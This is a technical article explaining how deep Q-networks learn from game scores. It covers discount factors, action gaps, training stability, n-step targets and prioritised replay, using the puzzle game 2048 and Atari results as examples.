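# Sparse Rewards and Short-Sighted Policies in Deep Q-Networks: What a Game Score Teaches and What Preferences Between States Add

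## Deep Q-networks, game scores and the game 2048

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment that gives it numerical rewards. In one of its best-known methods, the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network predicts how much reward each available action will bring in the long run, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), a paper from the company DeepMind, introduced the method and tested it on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The network received only the screen pixels and the changes in the game score. It beat every earlier method on six of the games and an expert human player on three.

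A game score is a convenient reward because the game already computes it. But agents that learn from a score often take immediate points that leave them in a worse position later. The puzzle game 2048 is a clear example. One explanation is that a single number after each move cannot convey long-term strategy. Some researchers have therefore also trained agents on judgements of which of two positions is better.

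### States, actions and returns

A *state* is the situation in which the agent has to choose. In 2048, it is the arrangement of numbers on the board. An *action* is one of the choices available in a state, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, written r, which in a game is usually the change in the score.

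The agent's goal is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. With γ = 1, a point counts the same whenever it comes, and with γ = 0, only the next reward counts. An agent sometimes has to turn down an immediate reward to get a high return, so the common phrase "maximising reward" is misleading here.

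The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent plays as well as possible. The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible afterwards, so V(s) equals the highest Q-value in s. An agent that knew the true Q-values would not need to plan. In 2048, it could look up the Q-values of the four possible slides and choose the slide with the highest one.

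Nobody can hand it those numbers, but they obey a useful identity, the Bellman equation. The Q-value of an action equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the best Q-value in the state that follows. Q-learning, the older algorithm on which DQN builds, turns this identity into a training target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The reward r is a fact that the agent has observed. The rest of the target is the agent's own current estimate. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate goes by the name of *bootstrapping*.

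### One training step

A DQN agent alternates between playing and fitting its network. In state s, it acts at random with probability ε. Otherwise it feeds s to the network, which has one output for each action, and takes the action with the highest output. The random moves provide evidence about actions whose value the network currently underestimates. Mnih and colleagues began with ε = 1 (purely random play), lowered it steadily to 0.1 over the first million frames, and left it there for the remaining nine million.

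The environment then supplies the reward r and the next state s′, and the agent stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a *replay buffer*, which held the most recent million frames in the Atari experiments. To learn, the agent draws a random batch of stored transitions, 32 at a time in those experiments, most of them from much earlier play. It doesn't learn from the newest transition alone because successive frames of a game are nearly identical and depend on the network's current policy. If the network favours moving left, nearly all the new data come from the left side of the screen, and Mnih and colleagues warned that such a loop can trap the network in a poor solution or make its estimates diverge. Drawing randomly from a large buffer breaks up the runs of similar frames and lets the agent learn from each experience many times.

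For every transition in the batch the algorithm computes the target y. The original version used the network itself for this, so that each update also shifted the targets. Later versions keep a second, frozen copy, the *target network*, and refresh it only now and then. If θ stands for the weights of the network in training and θ⁻ for those of the frozen copy, the algorithm reduces the squared error

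( r + γ max Q(s′,a′; θ⁻) − Q(s,a; θ) )²

by a small step of gradient descent on θ. When the move ended the game there is no next state, and the target is just r.

Suppose a move scores 8 points, γ is 0.99, and the frozen copy's highest output for the next state is 500. The target is then 8 + 495 = 503. If the network had predicted 450, the error is 53, and the update raises the prediction slightly. Only 8 of the 503 points in the target come from the game. The rest depend on the network's estimate of the next state, which is almost useless early in training.

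This procedure directly trains the network only to make accurate predictions, and good play comes from acting on them. A DQN that plays short-sightedly therefore has a flaw in its predictions or in the quantity it predicts.

### Clipped rewards

In the Atari experiments, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, and left zeros unchanged. They did this because scores run to single digits in some games and many thousands in others, and they wanted to use one learning rate for all of them. They acknowledged that, with this change, the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one.

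Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, described the effect of reward clipping in Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points. Clipping reduces that reward to 1, the same as for any other positive event, so the agent maximises how often it receives rewards rather than their sum. This is a good heuristic in many Atari games, but it is a different objective, and they found that it sometimes leads to visibly different behaviour. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two common ways in which designers replace the true objective with an easier one: clipping rewards, and discounting future rewards in training when the final evaluation does not.

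Two remedies adjust the training targets but still value a ghost above a minor bonus. Pop-Art, by van Hasselt and colleagues, rescales the targets to a mean of zero and a variance of one as learning proceeds, and adjusts the network's last layer at the same time so that its predictions don't change. Later Atari agents have mostly used a fixed function that shrinks large targets more than small ones. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this worked significantly better on those games.

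So when an Atari DQN ignores a big prize, the game score may be innocent, because the network never received it.

### The rules and arithmetic of 2048

The Italian web developer Gabriele Cirulli released 2048 in March 2014. *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048* (Guei, Chen and Wu, 2021) gives the rules in the form researchers use. The board has 4×4 cells and starts with two tiles in random places. Each tile has a value that is a power of 2. The player slides all the tiles up, down, left or right, and each goes as far as it can. When two tiles of value v meet, they merge into one tile of value 2v, and the player receives 2v points. A tile that has just merged cannot merge again in the same move. The game then puts a new tile on a random empty cell, a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1. The player wins by making a 2048-tile but can continue until no slide is possible.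 One slide can make several merges, and in one of the paper's examples an upward slide scores 76 points.

In 2048, the result of a slide is fixed, and only the new tile that follows is random. Researchers call the position after the slide and before the new tile the *afterstate*. A program can compute the afterstate and the points exactly for each of the four slides, so it only has to learn how good the afterstates are.

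A merge leaves the sum of the tiles unchanged, and the new tile after each move adds 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 on average. The total on the board therefore grows by an average of 2.2 per move, however well the player plays. A board with a 2048-tile has a total of at least 2,048, which takes about 930 moves to reach.

To build a 2ᵏ tile, the player builds two tiles of half the value and merges them for 2ᵏ points, so the total points earned, P, satisfy P(k) = 2P(k−1) + 2ᵏ. The total is (k−1)·2ᵏ if every new tile is a 2, and (k−2)·2ᵏ if every new tile is a 4, because the player then skips the merges that make 4s. Real games fall between these totals, close to the higher one.

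| Largest tile | Points for building it | Moves needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3,584 to 4,096 | about 230 |
| 1024 | 8,192 to 9,216 | about 465 |
| 2048 | 18,432 to 20,480 | about 930 |
| 32768 | 425,984 to 458,752 | about 14,900 |

Adding this up over the whole board gives the exact score at any moment as the sum of (k−1)·2ᵏ over all the tiles present, minus 4 for every 4-tile the game has dealt. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the tiles now on the board. Merging two 32s adds 64 points whether it happens now or fifty moves from now, so a player who merges them early gets the points sooner but gains no extra. A player misses out on points when the game ends too soon. Over a full game without discounting, a high score and good long-term play therefore almost always go together.

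In 2048, sliding left always gives the same immediate reward as sliding right, because the same runs of equal tiles merge either way. The same is true of up and down. But experienced players care about direction because they keep the largest tile in one corner with the next largest beside it. A slide the wrong way can pull the largest tile out of the corner and let a 2 take its place. The immediate reward does not reflect this difference, so a Q-network can learn about corners only through the second term of the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′).

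### A board on which the highest-paying move is a mistake

Take this position, with dots for empty cells:

```
 64   32   16    .
  .    .   16  128
  .    .   32   32
  .    .    .    .
```

Sliding left or right merges the two 32s in the third row for 64 points. Sliding up or down merges the two 16s in the third column for 32, so a player who looks only at the next reward slides left or right.

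Sliding left moves the 16 in the second row to the left edge, between two 64s, and leaves no two equal tiles next to each other. The new tile is a 2 or a 4 and matches no other tile on the board, so the next move is certain to earn no points. Sliding right is no better, because it moves the top row across and the two 16s again end up in different columns.

Sliding up instead merges the 16s for 32 points and moves the 128 into the corner. The top row becomes 64, 32, 32, 128, with the pair of 32s intact below it. Because the top row is full, no new tile can land in it. A slide to the left then merges both pairs of 32s for 128 points and leaves 64, 64, 128 at the top. A second left slide merges the 64s for another 128 points, and a third merges the 128s for 256. The four moves score at least 544 points in total, wherever the new tiles land.

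A player can probably recover from the sideways slide when nine cells are empty, but the same move on a crowded board may end the game.

The upward slide scores more points over four moves, which is reason enough to prefer it without appealing to tidy rows or safe corners. The sideways slide earns 32 more points immediately, so a Q-network will slide up only if its discounted estimate for the board after the upward slide is more than 32 points higher than its discounted estimate for the board after the sideways slide. The true difference at this position is large, but a badly trained network can still miss it.

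In *2048*, Saligram, Bhathal and Manihani (2025) describe a plain DQN for the game. The network receives the base-2 logarithms of the sixteen cells, passes them through two hidden layers of 256 units, and outputs one Q-value per slide. The agent chooses only among legal slides. It minimises the Huber loss instead of the squared error, which is sensible because the game's rewards range from 4 points to several thousand and the Huber loss grows more slowly for large errors.

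### Sparse, delayed and misleading rewards

When a DQN plays badly, authors often blame "sparse rewards", and the phrase covers at least three different troubles.

A reward is *sparse* if it is zero on nearly every step. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to get past several obstacles before scoring. An agent that starts with random moves may never score, and then the targets it computes contain only zero rewards and its own estimates of future reward.

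A *delayed* reward arrives many steps after the move that earned it. In Space Invaders, the points for a shot come when it lands, and by then the player has made other, unrelated moves. Rewards are plentiful in that game, but it is hard for the agent to work out which of its moves earned them. Mnih and colleagues noted that the gap between an action and its result can be thousands of time steps long.

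A *misleading* reward is frequent and prompt, but pursuing it lowers the return. An example is the 64 points for the sideways slide above, which reward the agent immediately for the wrong move.

Saligram and colleagues describe 2048 as a game of "sparse and delayed rewards", yet they also write that frequent small score changes mislead agents into poor strategies. These descriptions cannot both be right about the same points, and counting merges shows that the points are frequent. The board starts with two tiles, gains one with every move, loses one with every merge, and never holds more than sixteen, so after n moves the player must have made at least n − 14 merges. Some moves make two or three merges and others none, but over a game of 900 moves the average is very nearly one scoring merge per move, a rate that few games exceed.

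In 2048, rewards would be sparse for an agent rewarded only when it made a new largest tile. Going from a 1024-tile to a 2048-tile takes about 465 moves on average, and each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The usual agent instead receives the points for every merge. These rewards are frequent but sometimes misleading, and they are also delayed, because the benefit of keeping the large tiles in a corner appears only hundreds of moves later.

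The distinction matters because extra exploration helps an agent that never finds a reward, but does little for one that collects points on most of its moves and learns a poor policy from them.

MergeRL is a 2048 player whose Q-network learns partly from a language model's judgements of which of two boards is better. It is based on the claims that the score is misleading because it lacks information about long-term strategy, and that comparisons of boards can supply that information. These two claims need different evidence. If the score lacks this information, no learner should become strong at 2048 from the score alone, whatever its discount factor, network or length of training. If some learners do, the problem is how a DQN uses the score, and comparisons may still help, but as a shortcut to information the score already contains.

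## How discounting limits how far ahead a Q-network looks

Even if the score contains everything an agent needs for long-term play, the discount factor γ determines how much of the later score enters the Q-values. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. An agent that earned 1 point on every step forever would have a discounted return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This number is the *discount horizon*, roughly the number of steps ahead that still count. It is 10 for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The cut-off is gradual. At γ = 0.99, a reward keeps 37% of its weight at 100 steps away, 13% at 200 and less than 1% at 500.

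### What a 2048-tile is worth at the start

Building a 2048-tile takes about 930 moves. *The Mathematics of 2048* (2017) puts the minimum slightly higher, at 938.8 moves on average, because a few smaller tiles always remain on the board when the 2048-tile appears. The last merge scores 2,048 points. At γ = 0.99, those points are worth 2,048 × 0.99⁹³⁰ ≈ 0.18 at the start of the game. Merging two 2-tiles right away scores 4 points, about 22 times as much. At γ = 0.999, the last merge is worth about 800 points at the start, compared with 4 for merging the 2-tiles.

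Discounting also gives the agent a reason to merge tiles sooner, even though the game awards the same points whenever the merge happens. At γ = 0.99, the 64 points for merging two 32s are worth only about 39 if the merge comes fifty moves later.

Designers usually care about the undiscounted score and treat γ as a setting to tune. The best value depends on the task. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) showed this with small grid tasks that lasted 12 steps. A high γ did better when the agent had to accept a small penalty on the way to a large reward. In another task, the agent had time to collect both a small and a large reward only if it fetched the small one first. A low γ did better there, because an agent with a high γ went for the large reward first and ran out of time. This argument for a low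 γ does not apply to 2048, which has no time limit.

### Why discounting alone does not explain weak play

At γ = 0.99, keeping the board open in 2048 raises a DQN's discounted return even when a distant 2048-tile adds almost nothing to it, because an open board also earns points within the next 100 moves. A player on the way to a 2048-tile earns about 20 points per move on average. A steady 20 points per move is worth 2,000 points at this discount if the game goes on indefinitely, and about 190 if it ends after ten moves. An agent that correctly maximised this return would therefore try hard to keep its board open. If it managed that at every move, it would reach the large tiles even though they had almost no value to it in advance, so their low discounted value doesn't explain why the DQN plays badly.

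The agents that Saligram and colleagues trained lost long before they came close to building a 2048-tile. Their plain DQN averaged 1,443 points, and their agent trained with PPO, a method that adjusts a policy directly, averaged 1,831 at γ = 0.99. Games with these scores last fewer than 200 moves, and at γ = 0.99 a reward at the end of a 200-move game keeps more than an eighth of its weight when discounted back to the first move. For the agents with tunable settings, Saligram and colleagues searched for γ between 0.90 and 0.999 and kept the settings that produced the largest tiles by the end of 500-game trials. The search could therefore have picked a discount horizon of up to 1,000 moves, although trials that short would miss any benefit that appears only after longer training.

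Undiscounted learning is also possible in 2048. In *Mastering 2048 with Delayed Temporal Coherence Learning*, Jaśkowski (2016) used it to build the strongest 2048 program of its time.

### The action gap

To play well, a network only has to rank the actions in each state correctly. Its margin for error is the *action gap*, the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions.

Suppose the best action leads to a reward of 1 after k steps, and a mistake delays that reward by one step. The two Q-values are γᵏ and γᵏ⁺¹, so the gap is

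γᵏ − γᵏ⁺¹ = γᵏ(1−γ)

A low γ makes the factor γᵏ small, and a high γ makes 1 − γ small. The gap's derivative with respect to γ is γᵏ⁻¹(k − (k+1)γ), which is zero at γ = k/(k+1). The gap is largest there, at about 1/(ek), where e ≈ 2.718. For k = 100, the largest gap any discount factor can give is about 0.0037.

| γ | Discount horizon | Gap, reward 10 steps away | Gap, reward 100 steps away | Gap, reward 930 steps away |
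|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.035 | 0.000003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.009 | 0.0037 | 0.0000009 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the gap about 450 times larger for the most distant reward, but four times smaller for a reward 100 steps away.

This derivation covers only mistakes that delay the reward. If a mistake loses the reward, the gap is γᵏ, which keeps growing as γ approaches 1. Both kinds occur in 2048. An untidy board may take a few moves to repair, which doesn't lower the undiscounted score. A move that ends the game loses all later points. Most bad moves fall between these and make an early end slightly more likely. With the figures above, a move that adds a 1% chance of losing within ten moves lowers the board's value by about 18 discounted points, out of about 2,000. The network has to predict values to within about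 1% to rank that move below a safer one.

### How prediction errors hide a small gap

A network's Q-value predictions can become more accurate while its play gets worse. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex, 2017) gives an example. The true Q-values of two actions are 2 and 3, and the network predicts 0 and 1. Both predictions are off by 2, but the network still picks the right action. After more training, it predicts 2 and 1. The first prediction is now exact, but the network picks the wrong action.

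Roderick and colleagues used the game Breakout to show where this matters. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and the best strategy is to break through at the side so that the ball bounces around above the wall. Every bounce breaks a brick wherever the ball goes, so aiming affects only rewards much later. They compared the best and the worst of their networks that had trained for at least 30 million steps. In a frame where only moving left would save the ball, the Q-values were far apart. In a frame where every action still allowed the player to save the ball, both networks gave the actions nearly equal Q-values, and the two networks chose different actions. They expected these nearly equal Q-values to make a DQN's play fluctuate, and described Breakout agents whose average score fell from above 400 points to around 200 after further training.

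Small gaps alone did not make learning fail when Van Seijen and colleagues tested a chain of 50 states with a reward at each end. Moving left was the best action in every state, whatever the discount factor. They updated all states in turn, so exploration played no part. A table with a separate entry for each state worked at every γ. They also used a linear approximation that could represent the true values exactly but shared its weights among neighbouring states. With this approximation, the learned policy failed below some value of γ, and that threshold rose as more neighbours shared weights.

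They then multiplied the rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times larger, and the results barely changed. Adding 100 to all the values, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values, also made little difference. They concluded that the trouble comes from gap sizes varying greatly between states. By the formula above, the gap one step from the reward is about 175 times the gap fifty steps away at γ = 0.9, but only 1.6 times as large at γ = 0.99. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that minimising squared error tends to produce errors of similar size in all states, although states with small gaps need much smaller errors. They add that this explanation needs further experiments.

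So the gap in a state matters relative to the network's error there. The 0.0037 means little on its own, because a designer could multiply all the rewards by 100.

Their remedy, *logarithmic Q-learning*, trains the network on the logarithms of the values. The logarithms of γᵏ and γᵏ⁺¹ differ by −ln γ for every k, so a one-step delay produces the same gap near the reward and far from it. The method adds a small constant before taking the logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and uses separate outputs for positive and negative rewards. It does part of its averaging on the ordinary scale, because the average of logarithms is lower than the logarithm of an average. On the chain, it performed well at every discount factor.

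Van Seijen and colleagues then built the method into a DQN and tested it on 55 Atari games. In a search on six of them, the best γ was 0.96 for the logarithmic version and 0.99 for the ordinary DQN, or horizons of 25 and 100 steps. The logarithmic version performed strongly at 0.96, but they doubted that a better-suited horizon was the only reason. Much lower values, such as 0.5, did not help.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) instead changes the Bellman update so that inferior actions get lower values while the best policies stay the same.

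### Why a longer horizon makes training less stable

Raising γ is the simplest way to make a DQN value the distant future, but it also lets bootstrapping errors build up more. Suppose each round of fitting adds 0.1 points of overestimation to the predictions along one line of play. Each new set of targets also contains γ times the previous error, so the total error approaches 0.1/(1−γ), which is 10 points at γ = 0.99 and 100 points at γ = 0.999.

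Similar states create a worse problem. A board and its successor look much alike, so an update that raises the prediction for one usually raises it for the other. If the successor's prediction rises by g for every point the current one rises, the target rises by γg. When γg exceeds 1, each update moves the target further than the prediction, and the error grows exponentially if nothing else restrains it. At γ = 0.9, this happens only if g exceeds 1.11, but at γ = 0.9998, a g of 1.0003 is enough. A target network interrupts this feedback between refreshes but does not remove it.

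Pohlen, Piot and colleagues wrote in *Observe and Look Further* (2018) that 0.99 had been the highest discount factor to allow stable learning on all Atari games. They raised it to 0.999 by adding a *temporal consistency loss*, which penalises any update that changes the prediction for the next state. When they removed this loss, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance collapsed and the program often crashed with numerical errors. They also left the rewards unclipped and had the network predict roughly the square roots of the values. The larger version of the agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 games. The agent also learned from recordings of an expert player, so this result cannot be attributed to the longer horizon alone.

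*Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (Wang and Ueda, 2021) introduces the *convergent DQN*, or C-DQN, which changes the loss. For each transition, C-DQN computes two squared errors, the usual DQN error with a target from the frozen network and a second error with a target from the network in training. It minimises the larger of the two. When the algorithm refreshes the frozen copy, the two networks become identical, and both errors take the value of the second. That value cannot exceed the larger error before the refresh, so a refresh never increases the loss. A DQN can diverge only if refreshes do increase its loss.

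Minimising only the second error would also converge, but in the paper's tests a network trained this way barely learned to play Pong or Space Invaders, even though its loss was far lower than DQN's. C-DQN is weaker in random environments because the second error also penalises variation in the value of the next state. It did slightly worse than DQN on a highly random test problem. The same bias would arise for a Q-network playing 2048, which adds a random tile after every move.

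Wang and Ueda trained C-DQN with discount factors up to 0.9998, a horizon of 5,000 steps. Its most striking result was on Skiing, an Atari game in which the player races downhill through gates. The player loses a little reward on every step, but the game adds the five-second penalty for each missed gate only at the finish. A near-optimal run takes about 500 steps. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away has 0.7% of its full weight, and the agent can shrink it further by skiing more slowly, which makes the horizon it needs even longer. At γ = 0.9998, the same penalty keeps 90% of its weight.

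C-DQN scored −3,697 on Skiing, compared with −4,337 for an average human. A DQN with the same settings, including γ, scored −29,751, so the long horizon did not help without stable training. C-DQN also beat Agent57, a much larger system that chooses among several discount factors as it learns and scored −4,203. Wang and Ueda warn that the comparison with Agent57 is unfair, because they tuned their method of setting γ to suit Skiing. They also found that a large γ does not always help, since the network must then predict distant rewards that are often unrelated to the task.

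### Learning from short horizons while acting on a long one

In an ordinary DQN, the discount factor defines which returns the agent tries to maximise. It also sets the targets from which the network learns its internal features, the patterns it detects in a state. *Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, October 2026) separated these two roles.

The agent consists of four networks with discount factors of 0.75, 11/12, 34/35 and 0.99, which correspond to horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. All four learn from the same transitions, each with its own targets and loss, but only the 100-step network chooses actions. At every block of layers, each network adds the features of the network with the next-shorter horizon to its own. No gradient passes back through these added features, so the errors of a longer-horizon network never alter a shorter-horizon one.

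The argument for this design is that short-horizon targets move less during training. When the network's estimate for a state k steps ahead changes, the effect on the current target includes a factor of γᵏ. For a state 32 steps ahead, this factor is 21 times smaller at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.99. Che and colleagues checked this on 16 games by recomputing targets for the same recorded play at 51 points in training. In all 64 pairs of runs, targets drifted less for the three shorter-horizon networks than for the same networks trained at γ = 0.99.

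They compared the full agent with PQN, a relative of DQN that learns from many parallel games without a replay buffer. Over four runs of 2.5 million steps per game, the full agent had a better median result than PQN on 40 of 57 Atari games. The median gain was a modest 0.049 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human's score. The full agent was worse by more than 0.01 on ten games. Its mean final score was 1.065, against 0.932 for PQN. The four networks have about four times the parameters but added only 12% to the training time, because most of that time is spent running the games.

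The following table shows how the mean score changed when they altered one part of the design at a time.

| Change to the four-network agent | Final score | Average over training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients flow back to the shorter-horizon networks | −0.097 | −0.073 |
| No features passed on | −0.101 | −0.080 |
| All four discount factors set to 0.99 | −0.060 | −0.065 |
| All three shorter horizons set to 4 steps | −0.109 | −0.069 |
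| Order of the three shorter horizons reversed | −0.076 | −0.048 |
| Shorter-horizon networks frozen at random weights | −0.097 | −0.075 |
| One wide PQN network with as many parameters | −0.126 | −0.079 |

So neither size alone nor extra random features explain the gain. The evidence that short horizons in particular help is stronger for the average score over training than for the final score. Setting all four discount factors to 0.99 lowered the average score, with a 95% interval for the loss of 0.023 to 0.112. For the final score, the interval included zero, running from a gain of 0.101 to a loss of 0.202. Short horizons may mainly speed up learning within a fixed amount of training.

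Che and colleagues also tried one shared network with an output for each of the four discount factors. It reached 1.018, and 1.029 when they widened it to match the four networks' total parameter count. In a shared network, every loss changes the same features, and their analysis of a simplified model indicates that the longest horizon dominates because its values are the largest.

The approach took longer to help simulated dogs and humanoids learn to walk and run. The four-network agent did worse than its baseline on average over the first half of training, but by the end it did better in 465 of 720 matched pairs. Che and colleagues suggest that the short-horizon features may have to mature before they are useful.

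These results imply that a short horizon is harmful when an agent uses it to choose moves, but that features learned with a short horizon can help an agent pursue a longer-term return. In 2048, a network with a horizon of four or twelve moves could learn which merges are within reach and how crowded the board is about to become, and a longer-horizon network could use those features. Che and colleagues did not test 2048, and their acting network kept the usual horizon of 100 steps, so the method does not extend how far ahead the agent looks.

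*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) trains an agent that considers longer horizons when choosing actions. The agent learns returns for ten discount factors up to 0.999 and bases its actions on more than just the largest. On 33 of 50 Atari games, it beat a baseline that accounts for elapsed time, with an average improvement of 16%.

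## How credit for a late reward reaches earlier moves

A discount factor near 1 gives a distant reward enough weight to affect the Q-values, but the agent must still work out which of its moves earned that reward. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) describe this *credit assignment problem* as learning to associate actions with distant outcomes, and trace it to Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that every success depends on a vast number of earlier decisions. A DQN learns about late rewards only through bootstrapping, one transition at a time.

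### A corridor with one reward at the end

In a corridor of 20 positions, for example, an agent chooses at each position between a correct move, which takes it one position forward, and a wrong move, which ends the game. The correct move at position 20 earns 1 point, and every other move earns 0. With γ = 0.99, the true Q-value of the correct move is 1 at position 20, 0.99 at position 19 and 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83 at position 1.

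Suppose the replay buffer already contains some complete walks, so exploration plays no part, and the agent keeps its Q-values in a table that starts at all zeros. The frozen copy that supplies the estimates in the targets also starts at all zeros, so only the last move has a target above 0. Until the copy is refreshed, the agent learns nothing from the other 19 moves, however often it replays them. After the first refresh, the frozen copy has a value of 1 for position 20, so the target at position 19 becomes 0.99. The target at position 18 rises above 0 after the second refresh, and position 1's after the nineteenth.

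The published refresh interval for DQN is 10,000, but sources disagree about the unit. *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) gives it in network updates, while *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software library for training such agents, gives it in the agent's moves. DQN makes one update every four moves, so 19 refreshes take 760,000 moves (190,000 updates) if the interval is in updates, or 190,000 moves (47,500 updates) if it is in moves. Both totals are small beside the 50 million moves of a full training run in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). For a reward delayed by 1,000 moves, credit would take about 40 million moves to reach the earliest move under the first reading and 10 million under the second.

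Unlike an update to a table entry, an update to a neural network also changes the predictions for similar positions. Some of the reward's effect can therefore reach earlier moves before the target network's refreshes would carry it there.

Designers can also refresh the frozen copy more often. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) describes a descendant of DQN that refreshes it every 500 updates, which would cut the corridor's wait to 9,500 updates. Another method moves the copy a small fraction of the way towards the trained network after every update. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses a fraction of 0.005, so the copy lags by about 200 updates, and 19 such lags add up to about 3,800. But very frequent refreshes bring back the instability that the copy is meant to prevent. In *MDP Playground* (2019), lengthening the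 interval between refreshes from 80 to 800 improved a DQN's results and made them more consistent.

### Targets that include several rewards

An *n-step* target shortens the chain by adding up n observed rewards before it uses an estimate:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ,a′; θ⁻)

With n = 5, the last five moves of the corridor have the reward in their targets from the start, and three refreshes are enough for it to reach the first move's target.

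The drawback of multi-step targets is that the observed rewards depend on the moves the agent made, including random ones and those of older, weaker versions of the network. A one-step target avoids this because it assumes the best move from the next position onwards. Suppose the agent knows the correct moves but acts at random 10% of the time. Half of its random moves are correct, so 5% of all its moves are wrong. A five-step target for a correct first move is 0 if any of the next four moves is wrong. The table shows the effect in the corridor, where the true value of the first move is 0.83.

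| n | Refreshes before the reward affects the first move | Updates, at 10,000 per refresh | Value the agent finally learns for the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 190,000 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 6 | 60,000 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 3 | 30,000 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

Despite these low values, the agent still ranks the correct move higher in the corridor, because a wrong move is worth 0. The low values can do harm in a game where the best move leads to a difficult position, because the agent's past mistakes in that position lower its estimate of the move.

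A *λ-return* is a weighted average of the targets for every n. The n-step target has a weight of (1−λ)λⁿ⁻¹, and the full observed return gets the weight left over at the end of the game. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step target, and λ = 1 gives the full return. At λ = 0.9, the average n is about ten steps. After a perfect walk down the corridor, the first move's target would contain about 14% of the discounted reward before any refresh.

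Learning from the full return removes the chain, but every random event in the rest of the game adds noise to the target. Suppose 100 moves remain and the luck after each one independently changes the final score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The return then has a standard deviation of 100. To estimate a 5-point difference between the true values of two actions with a standard error of 2.5, the agent would need 3,200 games for each action. A one-step target with an exact estimate of the next state's value includes the luck of only one move, so 32 games for each action would be enough. This noise matters in 2048, where a random tile follows every move, although a network can combine what it learns from similar boards and doesn't need thousands of games from each.

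*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of bootstrapped updates needed to correct the initial error grows exponentially with the number of steps the reward is delayed. With full returns, the number of states whose estimates become noisier can also grow exponentially with the delay.

The corridor count above grows only in proportion to the delay, because it assumes that the agent fully learns each value before the next refresh. The wait grows exponentially with the delay if, for example, the agent has no frozen copy and sets each value to the plain average of all the targets it has computed for that value. The zeros from early training then stay in every average, and the first move's estimated value would take more than a hundred million complete walks to reach half its true value.

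### Finding the rewarded move in the replay buffer

A DQN draws its training batches uniformly from the replay buffer, so it seldom draws a rare success. At the usual Atari settings, it replays each transition eight times on average before discarding it (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, *Prioritized Experience Replay*, 2015).

Eight draws per transition are too few if the buffer contains only one complete walk down the corridor. Each draw can carry the reward back by at most one move, and the draws have to come in the right order. If refreshes are 10,000 updates apart, the agent has a 27% chance of drawing a given transition between refreshes, and the walk stays in the buffer for 25 refreshes. Even if one draw were enough to learn a value completely, the reward would travel back only about seven moves on average. More frequent refreshes could raise this average to eight at most.

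Schaul and colleagues measured how much the order of replay matters in the same kind of corridor, which they called the Blind Cliffwalk. They filled the buffer with every possible sequence of moves. According to *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019), n positions give 2ⁿ sequences, one of which succeeds, and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 transitions. With 16 positions, only one of the buffer's 131,070 transitions is rewarded. One agent drew transitions uniformly. A second agent learned exponentially faster by using an oracle that always picked the transition whose update would most reduce the total error.

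No real agent has such an oracle, so Schaul and colleagues used the size of the *temporal-difference (TD) error*, the difference between a transition's target and the current prediction. Their agent draws transition i with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

where pᵢ is either the size of the error plus a small constant or one divided by the transition's rank when the agent sorts the buffer by error. Setting α = 0 gives uniform replay. Because the agent now sees surprising transitions more often than they really occur, it makes its updates for them smaller to compensate. DQN with prioritised replay beat DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

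In the corridor, the rewarded transition has by far the largest error at first. After a refresh, the transition before it should have the largest error. But the agent recomputes an error only when it replays the transition, so the earlier transition keeps its old, low priority until it happens to be drawn. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that such transitions may wait a long time to be replayed. They also warn that random rewards can produce large errors from which the agent can learn little. A lucky tile in 2048 could produce such an error.

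Later results are mixed. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024), prioritised replay clearly helped in a simple chain, but when the agent had to choose actions, it helped only with small batches. It did not speed up learning in any of four more complex tasks. *Beyond The Rainbow* keeps prioritised replay but sets α to 0.2, well below the 0.6 and 0.7 that Schaul and colleagues chose.

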